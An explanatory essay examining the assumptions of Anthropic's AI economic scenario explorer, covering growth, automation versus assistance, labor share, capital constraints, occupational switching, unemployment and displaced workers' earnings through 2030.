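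By comparison, AI automates 9 percent of task instances by 2030 in the explorer's substantial scenario and 27 percent in the extreme one. The extreme scenario reaches about twice the 13 percent threshold, yet its research channel adds almost nothing. One reason is that the explorer doesn't model research improving AI. Another is that the 13 percent figure assumes a σ of 1, which rules out bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues think bottlenecks matter in reality, and they found that with bottlenecks, explosive growth requires AI to keep taking over new tasks fast enough. They add that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach a singularity.

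Korinek is one of the four economists behind that model, and Charles Jones worked on the 2019 one, so they knew how to build the feedback into the explorer. They left it out because the explorer only runs to 2030, but a singularity within six years of 2026 would affect growth rates before 2030.

Bottlenecks alone don't prevent very fast growth. In Epoch AI's GATE model, tasks are almost as hard to substitute for one another as in the explorer (GATE's default is equivalent to a σ of about 0.6). *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that world output in GATE can grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, though growth above 30 percent requires AI to be able to do 50 to 70 percent. Growth is this fast mainly because people can build AI workers much faster than the human workforce grows. When Potlogea and Ho added nervous investors, firms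 that can't capture all the benefits of their research, and workers who can't move between tasks, growth was still 12 percent a year with 40 percent of tasks automated.

But GATE also implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI's Stargate project had announced over several years. Its default forecast for 2027 was 23 percent growth, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. GATE also counts a task as automated as soon as AI can do it, which leaves out the time firms take to adopt the technology. These problems all concern how quickly the economy would change, so GATE is better evidence that a largely automated economy could grow very fast than that such an economy could arrive within a few years.

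### The case against double-digit growth

On the day Anthropic released the explorer, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) argued in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that it probably will not. They were responding to predictions such as the 10 to 15 percent a year that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested. They accept that AI's capabilities are exploding and will continue to do so, but they expect long delays before this affects GDP. They call growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. That baseline is more than twice the explorer's no-AI rate and only a little below the substantial scenario's growth in its final year.

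The economist Ben Moll, who also commented on the explorer's model, has bet on his view. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if US GDP per person, after inflation, rises by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The odds imply a 20 percent probability that MacAskill's side wins. The explorer's extreme scenario would meet the condition by 2030.

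The amount of capital the scenario requires is a good reason to side with Moll, at least for this decade. Its capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent above the no-AI path, and the extra capital is worth nearly two years of GDP, or about $66 trillion. Adding that much in three and a half years would take roughly half of GDP every year, on top of normal investment. Foreign savers could pay for some of it, but someone would still have to produce the chips, power plants and buildings. If capital responds a third as strongly in the extreme scenario, GDP ends up 21 percent above the no-AI path instead of 32.

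Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that bottlenecks limit how quickly AI raises growth. They fitted a model to more than 40 years of US data to find out how much past growth came from automation, and then ran it forward. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), the model projects output 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. In an article described in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones nonetheless calls AI likely the most transformative technology of the modern era and expects its capabilities to keep growing very rapidly.

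Dominic Coey accepts the model as an account of the past but doubts that its estimates will still hold with AI. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks in fixed proportions, whereas firms facing a bottleneck have a strong incentive to aim their research at it. For the same reason, the model cannot represent AI research that improves AI. The equation for finding new ideas may also change, since AI can help scientists search through earlier work and choose better experiments. Coey also argues that if AI systems can work as software engineers, the model should include a stock of digital workers that grows with investment, because the slow growth of the human workforce is the main constraint on output.

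Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. His objections to the single stock of ideas and the historical research equation apply equally to the explorer. His objection about digital workers applies less, because in the explorer, capital can already take over tasks and the capital stock can grow in response.

In the explorer's formula, bottlenecks limit how much AI can raise productivity, but they don't by themselves determine how fast it rises. If AI eventually did all knowledge work for free while physical work stayed exactly as it is, TFP would be about 2.6 times as high. That would add less than 1 percent a year to growth if spread over a century, but more than 9 percent a year if spread over ten years, before counting any extra capital. Moll and Imas's argument about delays therefore seems stronger for the period to 2030 than the argument from weak links.

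### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The feedback models assume that AI makes a real difference to AI research, but close observers disagree about whether it does. According to CSET's January 2026 report *When AI Builds AI*, some see the use of AI in AI laboratories as the start of a self-improvement loop. Others compare it to earlier tools, such as modern programming languages or the spreadsheet, that made people more productive without leading to explosive progress.

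Jack Clark leans toward the first view. In *Automating AI Research* (Import AI, May 2026), he predicts that an AI model could train its own successor without human help within a year or two, though not in 2026. He expects this to happen first with smaller models, because the most advanced ones are expensive and depend on the hard work of many people.

If an AI model trained its own successor, that wouldn't prove that an explosion had begun. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI can do a growing share of the research while progress stays on its old trend. This would be the weaker kind of feedback in Aghion, Jones and Jones's model, where smarter machines help build their successors but not by enough to start an explosion.

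## Whether AI replaces or assists workers, and who gains

In the explorer's model, workers earn a wage for tasks they do with AI's help, while owners of capital are paid for tasks AI does alone. The automation share, ψ, and the new-task ratio, ρ (the number of new tasks for people per task automated), determine how much work moves from workers to owners of capital. The table shows what these settings imply for 2030, as a percentage of all the work people did before AI, weighted by pay.

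| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation share (ψ) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New-task ratio (ρ) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Work AI takes over | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| New work for people | 1% | 2.25% | 0% |
| Net loss of work for people | 1% | 6.75% | 27% |

AI performs 2.5 times as much work in the extreme scenario as in the substantial one, but the net loss for people is four times as large, because AI does more of the work alone and creates no new tasks.

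### How much AI does alone

The evidence for ψ comes from records of Claude use. In the September 2025 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, Appel and colleagues classified about half of conversations on Claude's consumer site as automation. For businesses that connect Claude to their own software, the figure was 77 percent. Korinek and colleagues therefore take 0.50 to describe how people use chat assistants today. Their value of 0.90 describes a world in which people mostly use AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own.

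Chat use hasn't moved steadily toward that world. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that the automated share on the consumer site rose from 41 percent in January 2025 to 49 percent in August, then fell to 45 percent in November. In Anthropic's (2026) next sample, from early February, assisted use rose from 52 to 53 percent, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Automation also fell sharply in business traffic, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified.

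But people are also moving from chat to products that leave more to the AI. In June, Anthropic (2026) compared chat and its similar product Cowork with Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Producing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, compared with a median of one human prompt in Claude Code. About two thirds of the overall difference in autonomy arose because people delegated more of the same kinds of work. If more work moves to such tools, ψ will rise even if nobody changes how they use chat.

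These records don't quite measure automation as the model defines it, which is that no worker earns anything for the instance. Anthropic counts a conversation as automated if the user gives an instruction such as "translate this document" and adds little else, or asks for an edited email and then for a more casual version. In both cases a person is still at the keyboard, and an employer is probably still paying for that person's time, so the chat figure probably overstates ψ. Business software that sends requests to Claude without a person present fits the definition better.

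The model also weights tasks by pay. In work conversations that match the tasks of the best-paid third of occupations, people took about 1.5 times as many turns as in conversations that match those of the worst-paid third. If people stay most involved in the most valuable work, the automation share weighted by pay is lower than a simple count of conversations suggests. For current use, 0.50 seems easier to defend than 0.75, but a rapid shift to agents could change that well before 2030.

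### New tasks for people

The values for ρ draw on historical evidence from *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), which estimates how much automation has reduced demand for US workers since the Second World War and how much new tasks have increased it. Computers, for example, replaced some office work but created jobs in programming, database design and computer security.

From 1947 to 1987, automation reduced the demand for labor by 0.48 percent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent, so ρ, the ratio of the gain to the loss, was close to 1. From 1987 to 2017, the loss grew to 0.70 percent a year and the gain fell to 0.35 percent, so ρ was 0.5. The modest scenario continues the later pattern, and the other two assume that AI creates fewer new tasks than earlier technologies did.

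Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred automation and new tasks from changes in the share of each industry's income that went to workers, rather than by counting tasks. They removed the part of each change that wages and the cost of capital could explain, then attributed any remaining fall to automation and any remaining rise to new tasks. If an industry automated some work and created other work within the same five years, this method captures only the difference. That understates both effects and makes the ratio for 1987–2017 too low. If each effect were 0.35 points larger than estimated, for instance, the ratio would be 0.67 instead of 0.5.

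But these are averages over decades, and the explorer covers less than four years. New kinds of work may take longer to appear than old ones take to disappear, so ρ could be near zero for a few years and recover later. In the model, a new task appears as soon as AI takes over an old one, and workers start on it immediately.

An early example of new work comes from Anthropic itself. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote. They responded by building tools to keep track of the agents and by monitoring what they did, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work".

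This suggests that a ρ of exactly zero is too pessimistic, even for a company that has reorganized itself around AI. But checking an agent's code may not be a new task. It could equally be what remains of the old task of writing code, which would mean a lower ψ instead of a higher ρ. The choice hardly matters for most of the model's results, because they depend mainly on the net loss of work.

### How workers' share of income changes

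Before AI, workers receive 60 percent of national income. For small changes, the model's formula for what AI does to that share is

percentage change in labor share ≈ −(1 − ρ)ψmd + (1 − σ)ψmda − (1 − σ) × ⅔ × Δr

where md is the share of task instances AI performs, a is the gain per task, and Δr is the percentage rise in the price of renting capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5. Each term stands for a separate channel.

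- **Lost tasks.** When AI takes over a contract review, the whole payment for it moves from workers to owners of capital, even if the AI is only slightly cheaper than the paralegal who used to do it. New tasks give some of this back. In the substantial scenario, the net loss lowers the labor share by 6.75 percent.
- **Cheaper automated work.** Automated contract reviews become cheap, but a client meeting still takes an hour of a lawyer's time. Because extra reviews are a poor substitute for meetings, a larger part of spending goes to the work that people still do. This raises the labor share by about 2 percent.
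- **Dearer capital.** If servers and other equipment become more expensive to rent, the tasks they perform cost more. People can't easily do without those tasks, so more of their spending goes to owners of capital. This lowers the labor share by 1.5 percent.

Together these changes reduce the labor share by about 6 percent of its starting value, or a little under 4 percentage points. In the full model, it falls from 60 to 56.1 percent. If AI only assisted workers, ψ would be zero and only changes in the price of capital would affect the labor share.

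### Why the average wage can still rise

Korinek and colleagues show that if the return on capital doesn't change, the average wage rises with productivity, no matter how many tasks workers lose. The wage gain is then m × d × a, which doesn't include ψ or ρ. In the substantial scenario, this is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.054, or about 5.5 percent.

The model divides all income between workers and owners of capital, so a productivity gain that doesn't raise the return on capital has to raise wages. Suppose investors can always build more servers at the same cost. If automated contract review earned an unusually high return, they would add servers until competition pushed its price down to cost. Buyers would then keep the saving and spend it on other things, and the firms producing those things would compete for workers. The economists Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning made the general argument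 in 2019.

The argument holds only if AI suppliers compete. A company with the only system able to review contracts could charge slightly less than a paralegal and keep most of the saving as profit. The result also applies only to the average wage. In the model, pay in knowledge work falls behind pay elsewhere while workers change occupations.

### What happens when capital is scarce

Investors can't always build more servers at the same cost, especially within a few years. When many firms want to automate at once, they bid up the price of equipment, and its owners take part of the gain. Each 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital lowers the average wage by two thirds of a percent.

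The model sets the capital supply elasticity, ε, at 3, meaning that a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital leads to 3 percent more capital. Korinek and colleagues also ran the substantial and extreme scenarios with ε at 1, at 6 and infinite. All results in the table except the return and the labor share are percentage differences from the no-AI path in 2030.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 6 | Unlimited |
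|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Substantial** | | | | |
| GDP | +6.4 | +8.3 | +9.1 | +10.0 |
| Average wage | −1.6 | +2.1 | +3.7 | +5.6 |
| Capital stock | +9.3 | +13.8 | +15.7 | +18.2 |
| Net return to capital, % a year | 7.6 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Labor share, % of income | 55.1 | 56.1 | 56.5 | 57.0 |
| **Extreme** | | | | |
| GDP | +21.3 | +32.4 | +37.2 | +43.3 |
| Average wage | −9.2 | +9.7 | +18.3 | +30.1 |
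| Capital stock | +33.5 | +56.3 | +67.1 | +82.2 |
| Net return to capital, % a year | 10.3 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Labor share, % of income | 41.2 | 45.2 | 46.9 | 49.1 |

GDP rises substantially in every column, but the average wage in the extreme scenario ranges from 9.2 percent below the no-AI path to 30.1 percent above it. At the low end, the average worker earns less in 2030 than in mid-2026, despite four years of very fast growth. Workers' total income (GDP times the labor share) is 17 percent below the no-AI path when ε is 1 and 17 percent above it when supply is unlimited. The explorer's finding that workers' total income holds up in all three scenarios therefore depends on setting ε at 3. Interpolation between the runs suggests that the average wage matches the no-AI path at an ε of roughly 1.6 in both scenarios.

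### "So-so" automation

Wages are most at risk when AI takes over a lot of work but does it only slightly more cheaply than people. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies". Their example is automated customer service, which has replaced many human representatives even though people generally consider it poor. They argue that "brilliant" automation threatens wages less, because large savings make people richer and so create demand for workers elsewhere.

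In the explorer's model, automating a task requires equipment to replace the worker, even if the saving is small. A small saving adds little to the income available to share, but the demand for equipment still raises the price of capital. More AI use increases both the total saving and the demand for equipment, so whether the average wage rises or falls depends, to a first approximation, on ψ, ρ, ε and the gain per task, not on the amount of AI use.

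The model's equations show how small a gain counts as so-so. If the gain per task in the substantial scenario were 0.30, as in the modest scenario, instead of 0.45, and everything else stayed the same, GDP in 2030 would still be more than 7 percent higher than without AI, but the average wage would be barely higher. At 0.30, AI makes the work 26 percent cheaper, which most firms would consider a good deal.

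Korinek and colleagues give an example that is worse for workers. It combines the substantial scenario's capability, adoption and gain per task with the extreme scenario's automation share, new-task ratio and search discount, and sets ε at 1. GDP ends up 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, but workers' total income falls by the equivalent of 4.3 percent of GDP without AI. Workers would have received 60 percent of that GDP, so they lose about 7 percent of their income.

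### Whether the economy can add that much capital

Korinek and colleagues based their ε on a 2022 model by Ben Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, in which households hold more wealth when returns are higher. Its setting is equivalent to an ε of about 6. But the model's economy takes decades to adjust fully, and Moll and his co-authors note that much of the evidence points to a weaker response. Korinek and colleagues halved this to 3. At that value, a one-percentage-point rise in the return still increases the capital stock by about 26 percent. They didn't go lower because firms can finance and build computing equipment quickly.

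A rough calculation, which isn't in the technical report, suggests that 3 is too high. The substantial scenario needs $16 trillion of extra capital and the extreme one $66 trillion. Spread evenly over three and a half years, that is $4.6 trillion or $19 trillion a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). The substantial scenario requires about six times that amount every year, and the extreme scenario about 25 times.

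If the four companies doubled their spending every year, they would invest about $11 trillion between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, including $5.9 trillion in 2029 alone, about a sixth of US GDP. The substantial scenario has about the same amount of extra capital when ε is 1, and the average wage still falls in that run.

The calculation probably overstates the capital needed, because in the model servers lose 5 percent of their value a year, like any other capital. With a net return of 6.5 percent, the owner of a $100 machine needs $11.50 a year, so a dollar's worth of automated work each year takes $8.70 of capital. If servers lost 20 percent of their value each year, the owner would need $26.50, and the same dollar of work would take only $3.80 of equipment. Applying the 20 percent rate to the capital that automation requires, and leaving the rest unchanged, reduces the total to about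 $10 trillion in the substantial scenario and a little over $40 trillion in the extreme one, though firms would have to replace the equipment much more often.

On those figures, the substantial scenario would need an extraordinary investment boom, and the extreme scenario looks out of reach by 2030. But a shortage of equipment wouldn't necessarily push wages down as far as it does in the runs with an ε of 1. In the model, the user sets how much firms adopt AI, and firms keep using it as long as it costs less than a worker. In reality, expensive or unavailable computing power would also slow adoption, so workers would keep more of their tasks. A user who doubts that the economy can build that much equipment should therefore lower both the adoption share and ε.

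### Whether exposed occupations will shrink

Knowledge employment falls in all three scenarios, but according to Anthropic, some economists who reviewed the model thought the occupations most exposed to AI might grow instead. For instance, if AI makes software much cheaper to write, companies may want so much more of it that they need more programmers.

When AI assists work, its effect on hours depends on σ. Suppose AI lets a paralegal review 57 percent more contracts per hour, the gain in the substantial scenario. The price of a review falls, and clients order more reviews. Paralegals' total hours rise only if orders grow by more than 57 percent.

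| σ | Change in contract reviews | Change in hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +25% | −20% |
| 0.8 | +43% | −9% |
| 1.0 | +57% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +96% | +25% |

Cheaper tasks need fewer workers when σ is below 1 and more when it is above 1. The model uses 0.5, but economists use a range of values. Acemoglu and Restrepo use 0.8 for whole industries and cite estimates of 0.4 to 0.7 for individual firms. The industry figure is higher because customers can switch between firms as well as change what they buy. Korinek and colleagues mention a study of occupations that puts σ above 1, while Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume a value below 0.5.

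A single σ for the whole economy also hides large differences between kinds of work. A company may order far more software if the price halves, but it still files only one tax return a year. Programmers could therefore gain work from the same technology that takes work from tax preparers, but the model can't show this because it puts both in one pool.

However, most of the decline in knowledge employment comes from work that AI does alone. In the substantial scenario, net automation accounts for about nine tenths of the shift toward other occupations, and σ would have to exceed about 3.6 for the remaining human work to make up for it. In the modest scenario, where AI does only half of its work alone and creates more new tasks, σ would have to exceed about 2.4. The objection is therefore much stronger if AI mainly assists people or creates many new tasks than if the scenarios' automation shares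 are right.

The explorer can't show whether AI will replace or assist workers, because with σ at 0.5 and ρ no higher than 1, AI always reduces the number of knowledge workers the model's economy needs, however the user answers the five questions.

Early reports from firms tend to suggest that employment is shrinking slowly. People at 58 companies that use Claude, interviewed for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), described few layoffs but less hiring. At Anthropic itself, junior positions make up a smaller share of technical hiring than before, even as each employee produces more. Neither source can show what is happening to an occupation as a whole, because cheaper legal or software work may create jobs at customers' firms or at new firms that could not have afforded it before.

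## How long displaced workers take to find new jobs

In the explorer's model, knowledge workers whom firms no longer need have to find jobs in other occupations. This would cause no unemployment if everyone could change jobs immediately, but the model assumes three delays: people search less effectively outside their old occupation group, growing occupations take time to advertise jobs, and knowledge workers' pay falls too slowly to keep them all employed. The explorer's fifth question covers only the difficulty of changing occupation groups, which is measured by the search discount, μ.

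### One month in the model's labor market

The model starts from normal times, when 3.8 percent of the labor force is unemployed (2.9 percent of knowledge workers and 5.4 percent of everyone else). It then repeats the same steps every month:

1. AI takes over more tasks, so firms want fewer knowledge workers at current pay. Other occupations want more workers, because a richer economy buys more of what they produce.
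2. Knowledge workers' pay moves a small part of the way toward the level at which firms would employ all of them.
3. Firms cut the knowledge jobs they don't want at that pay. They start by not replacing people who quit, and if that isn't enough, they lay off the rest.
4. Other occupations advertise jobs to replace people who quit and to fill part of their shortage.
5. Unemployed people look for work in both groups, but less effectively outside their old one. Anyone who changes groups belongs to the new one from then on.

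In the last step, hires in each group depend on the number of openings, v, and the amount of effective search, S:

hires = 0.76 × S × v / (S^1.27 + v^1.27)^(1/1.27)

For jobs outside knowledge work, S is the number of unemployed people from those occupations plus μ times the number of unemployed knowledge workers. If μ is 0.08, 100 unemployed coders looking for work as electricians count as eight unemployed electricians. Monthly hires can't exceed 76 percent of S, however many openings there are. In normal times, an unemployed knowledge worker in the model has about an 18 percent chance each month of finding another knowledge job and a bit under a 4 percent chance of finding a job outside knowledge work.

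In normal times, 0.63 percent of knowledge workers quit each month. In the substantial scenario, the number of knowledge jobs falls by only about 0.2 percent a month even in 2029, when the decline is fastest. Firms can therefore make the whole cut by not replacing some of the people who quit, and the model should produce no layoffs. Unemployment still rises because people who quit knowledge jobs find fewer openings. In the extreme scenario, the number of knowledge jobs falls by about 1 percent a month in 2028 and 2029, faster than people quit, so firms lay people off and advertise almost no knowledge jobs.

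*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) also finds that AI can reduce human employment without anyone being fired. It simulates a labor market in which firms start with 250 positions and AI workers cost 70 percent of the human wage. At that price, AI reduces human employment by 12.2 workers, mostly through layoffs. If firms can't dismiss anyone, human employment still falls by 5.0 workers because AI fills some of the openings.

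### Where the search discount comes from

Korinek and colleagues estimated μ for normal times using 2010 to 2019 data from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. They removed job changes that were only coding errors. Among unemployed people who found jobs, 19 percent of knowledge workers moved to other occupations, and 11 percent of people from other occupations moved into knowledge work.

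These percentages depend on how fast each group is hiring as well as on how hard it is to change groups. If other occupations hire h times as fast as knowledge occupations for each effective searcher, the odds that a knowledge worker's new job is outside knowledge work are μ × h. For someone moving in the opposite direction, the odds are μ / h. Multiplying the two removes h and leaves μ², so

μ = √(19/81 × 11/89) = √(0.23 × 0.12) = 0.17

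The modest scenario uses this value. The substantial scenario uses 0.08 and the extreme scenario uses 0.04, because Korinek and colleagues expect people displaced by AI to have more trouble than job seekers did in the 2010s. They point out that only 10 percent of unemployed managers and professionals who find work leave knowledge occupations, which implies a μ of about 0.09. They also argue that changing groups gets harder when many people try at once, before other occupations have created enough jobs for them.

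Neither argument is very strong. In the same data, 28 percent of sales and office workers leave knowledge occupations when they find work, which by a similar calculation implies a μ of roughly 0.3. If AI displaces call center staff and clerks before managers, μ should therefore be higher than 0.17. The model also already accounts for crowding, since each searcher's chance of finding work falls when there are more searchers per opening, and the posting speed already delays the new jobs. Lowering μ as well would partly double-count the problem.

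There is better evidence that people who lose long-held jobs do worse than the average job seeker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers 3.3 million people who lost a job they had held for at least three years between 2023 and 2025, because their employer closed or moved, had too little work or abolished their position. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of them were employed, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent were no longer in the labor force. If they had lost their jobs evenly over the three years and found new ones at the survey's normal rate of 22 percent a month, about 13 percent would have been without work, rather than 34 percent. Some may have found a job and lost it again, but the gap still suggests that the normal rate is too high for displaced workers. The figures don't show that changing occupation groups is the reason.

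### What an answer in months means

Most people have no opinion about the value of μ, so the question is about how many months it would take someone displaced by AI to find a job in a new occupation. Korinek and colleagues convert the answer with

μ = 0.17 × 3 / months

An answer of three months, which Anthropic describes as the normal length of a job search, gives a μ of 0.17. Six months gives 0.085, a year gives 0.043, and "never" gives zero. The value of μ can't exceed 1.

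This conversion makes the model more pessimistic than the answer. The question is about people who have to change occupation, but three months is the length of an ordinary search, and most ordinary searches end in the same occupation group. The table shows how long knowledge workers would take to change groups in the model if they could find work only outside knowledge work.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
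|---|---|---|---|
| Search discount (μ) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Answer in months that gives this μ | 3 | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| Months until half have a job, with normal hiring | 19 | 40 | 81 |
| Months until half have a job, with unlimited openings | 5 | 11 | 22 |

A user who thinks that changing occupation takes three months therefore gets a model in which changing groups usually takes much longer. μ would have to be close to 1 to match the user's answer literally. The mismatch is smaller than the table suggests, because a new occupation needn't be in the other group. A teacher who becomes a human resources manager has changed occupation, but the model treats this as an ordinary job change. The mismatch matters most in the extreme scenario, where knowledge occupations stop hiring and nearly all the unemployed have to leave them.

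Past experience with technology suggests a smaller delay than the substantial scenario assumes. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels followed more than 20,000 Americans through their careers. People who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking took about one month longer to find work than those who lost jobs in more stable fields. Adding one month to the usual three months gives a μ of about 0.13, between the values in the modest and substantial scenarios. But those occupations shrank over decades, and the explorer's scenarios take less than four years.

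### How fast growing occupations advertise jobs

Each month, employers in growing occupations advertise jobs to replace people who quit and to fill a share of their worker shortage. This share, called the posting speed, is 0.10 in the modest scenario, 0.25 in the substantial one and 0.50 in the extreme one. If these occupations were short of 100,000 workers, employers would try to hire an extra 10,000, 25,000 or 50,000 people that month. The model limits the posting speed because employers need time to recruit and train people.

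Korinek and colleagues call the speed at which employers post jobs an assumption and give no data for it. This assumption makes the extreme scenario milder, because employers respond five times as fast in it as in the modest scenario. Employers might respond faster if they expected a boom, but a larger shortage could just as easily slow them down, because a construction company that suddenly wants a third more electricians also needs experienced electricians to supervise the new ones.

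Posting jobs faster helps only up to a point. With μ at 0.04 and hires limited to 76 percent of effective search, at most about 3 percent of unemployed knowledge workers can move to other occupations each month, even if openings far outnumber job seekers. Raising μ would therefore probably lower unemployment in the extreme scenario more than raising the posting speed.

### Whether pay or employment falls

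When firms need fewer knowledge workers, either pay falls until firms are willing to employ everyone, or it stays up and some people lose their jobs. The mix depends on the model's wage rigidity, ξ, which is the share of the gap between actual pay and the pay that would keep everyone employed that remains after a year. All three scenarios set ξ to 0.5, so half the gap closes each year. If full employment required knowledge workers to earn 20 percent less than the general wage, their pay would fall to about 11 percent below it after one year and 15 percent below it after two.

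The evidence on how readily pay adjusts is mixed. Employers usually reset pay once a year and rarely cut it, which suggests a ξ of about 0.9 for people who keep their jobs, but pay for new hires is much more flexible. Korinek and colleagues chose a value in between because they expect pay to fall when a shock is large, visible and permanent. They note that pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020, and that inflation reduced real wages by several percent within two years after 2021.

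They also reran the extreme scenario with other values. The table gives pay as the difference from the no-AI path in 2030, and the change in employment from mid-2026.

| | Fully flexible (ξ = 0) | Default (0.5) | ξ = 0.75 | Very rigid (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for half the gap to close | none | 1 year | 2.4 years | 7 years |
| Knowledge workers' pay | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
| Pay in other occupations | +70.1% | +33.6% | +25.8% | +21.1% |
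| Knowledge employment | −1.3% | −21.5% | −25.9% | −28.5% |
| Knowledge workers' unemployment | 2.6% | 17.9% | 21.7% | 24.0% |

The same technology can therefore produce either very low unemployment or the worst unemployment in the table, depending on how rigid pay is. Knowledge workers' total earnings (pay times employment) fall by about 43 percent with fully flexible pay, 31 percent with the default and 27 percent with very rigid pay. Rigid pay protects the group's total income somewhat, but it concentrates the loss on the people without jobs. Pay rigidity matters much less in the substantial scenario, where raising the rigidity setting ξ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases knowledge workers' unemployment only from 4.5 to 5.4 percent.

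The fully flexible case also shows a weakness in the model, because almost no knowledge workers leave their group even though they earn about a third of what other workers earn. In the model, people change groups only after they become unemployed, and higher pay elsewhere does not make them more likely to quit or to search outside their group. In reality, many accountants would retrain or take any other job they could get if electricians earned three times as much. Their leaving would limit the fall in accountants' pay and leave more accounting jobs for others.

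The default case has a milder version of this problem, with pay 51 percent higher outside knowledge work. The extreme scenario therefore probably overstates how far the two groups' fortunes would diverge, unless the barriers between occupations are so high that better pay wouldn't lead more workers to switch.

### How 14 percent can lose their jobs when unemployment is 12 percent

The extreme scenario's unemployment rate of 11.9 percent is consistent with NPR's account, in which nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI. NPR's figure covers people displaced over several years, while the unemployment rate covers people out of work at the start of 2030.

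The explorer shows displacement as a flow of workers between 2026 and 2030. 葛 (2026) gives the figures for the extreme scenario in *程序员转行电工？*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

| Percent of all workers | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| In knowledge work, 2026 | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| In knowledge work, 2030 | 59.7 | 48.7 |
| Displaced | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Crossed over to other occupations | 1.8 | 5.2 |
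| Still need to move | 0.7 | 8.3 |

NPR reports the 13.5 percent as "nearly 14%". The 5.2 percent who have crossed over are 39 percent of that group, which NPR reports as "less than half". The other 8.3 percent are unemployed because of AI. Adding the 3.8 percent who are out of work in normal times gives about 12 percent, which matches the model's unemployment rate apart from rounding and slightly different denominators. In the substantial scenario, the same calculation adds 0.7 and 3.8 to give 4.5 percent, and the model's unemployment rate is 4.6 percent.

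The 13.5 percent of workers counted as "displaced" is the net fall in the number of people doing knowledge work, not the share who lost their jobs to AI. Many more people than that leave a job at some point in three and a half years, and some of those counted as displaced quit and then couldn't find another knowledge job. Knowledge workers' unemployment rate, 17.9 percent, is higher than the overall rate because it excludes other workers, whose unemployment rate falls from 5.4 to about 4 percent as their occupations hire.

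### What displaced workers earn afterwards

In the model, workers who change occupations immediately earn the same as everyone already in the new one. Displaced knowledge workers who have found jobs in other occupations by 2030 therefore earn more than knowledge workers who kept their jobs, by 6 percent in the substantial scenario and 51 percent in the extreme one.

Research on job loss mostly finds that displaced workers earn less in their new jobs. Korinek and colleagues cite losses of 10 to 20 percent, concentrated among those who change occupation, and acknowledge that their model includes no such loss. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* (Huckfeldt, 2022) found that the loss falls mainly on people who end up in lower-skill occupations, and that both its risk and its size are greater in a recession.

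Technology seems to make the losses larger. Braxton and Taska's *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023) attributes 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They measured how much each occupation had changed using the skill requirements in online job advertisements. When new jobs in their old occupation require skills they don't have, people move to occupations where their old skills are still useful but pay less. Braxton and Taska found that the result came from people who left the occupations most exposed to technological change.

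The Goldman Sachs economists found that, over ten years, the real earnings of people displaced by technology grew almost 10 percentage points less than those of people who never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Lichtenberg also reports that the losses were about half as large for young, college-educated and urban workers, who changed occupations more easily. That is encouraging for many of those the explorer calls knowledge workers, but the college graduates often moved up into more analytical work, the kind AI affects in the explorer.

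In January 2026, about 49 percent of displaced workers who had gone from one full-time job to another were earning at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The survey doesn't identify people who lost their jobs to AI, so it can't show that AI caused the decline.

*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* found much smaller losses. Swedish workers whose occupations declined lost about 2 to 5 percent of their cumulative earnings between 1986 and 2013, compared with similar workers, although the lowest-paid people in each occupation lost considerably more. The study counts everyone who started in a declining occupation, including those who never lost a job, so its average loss is lower than that of displaced workers. It is probably the better comparison for the substantial scenario, where knowledge work shrinks slowly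 and firms don't need to lay anyone off. The research on displaced workers fits the extreme scenario better.

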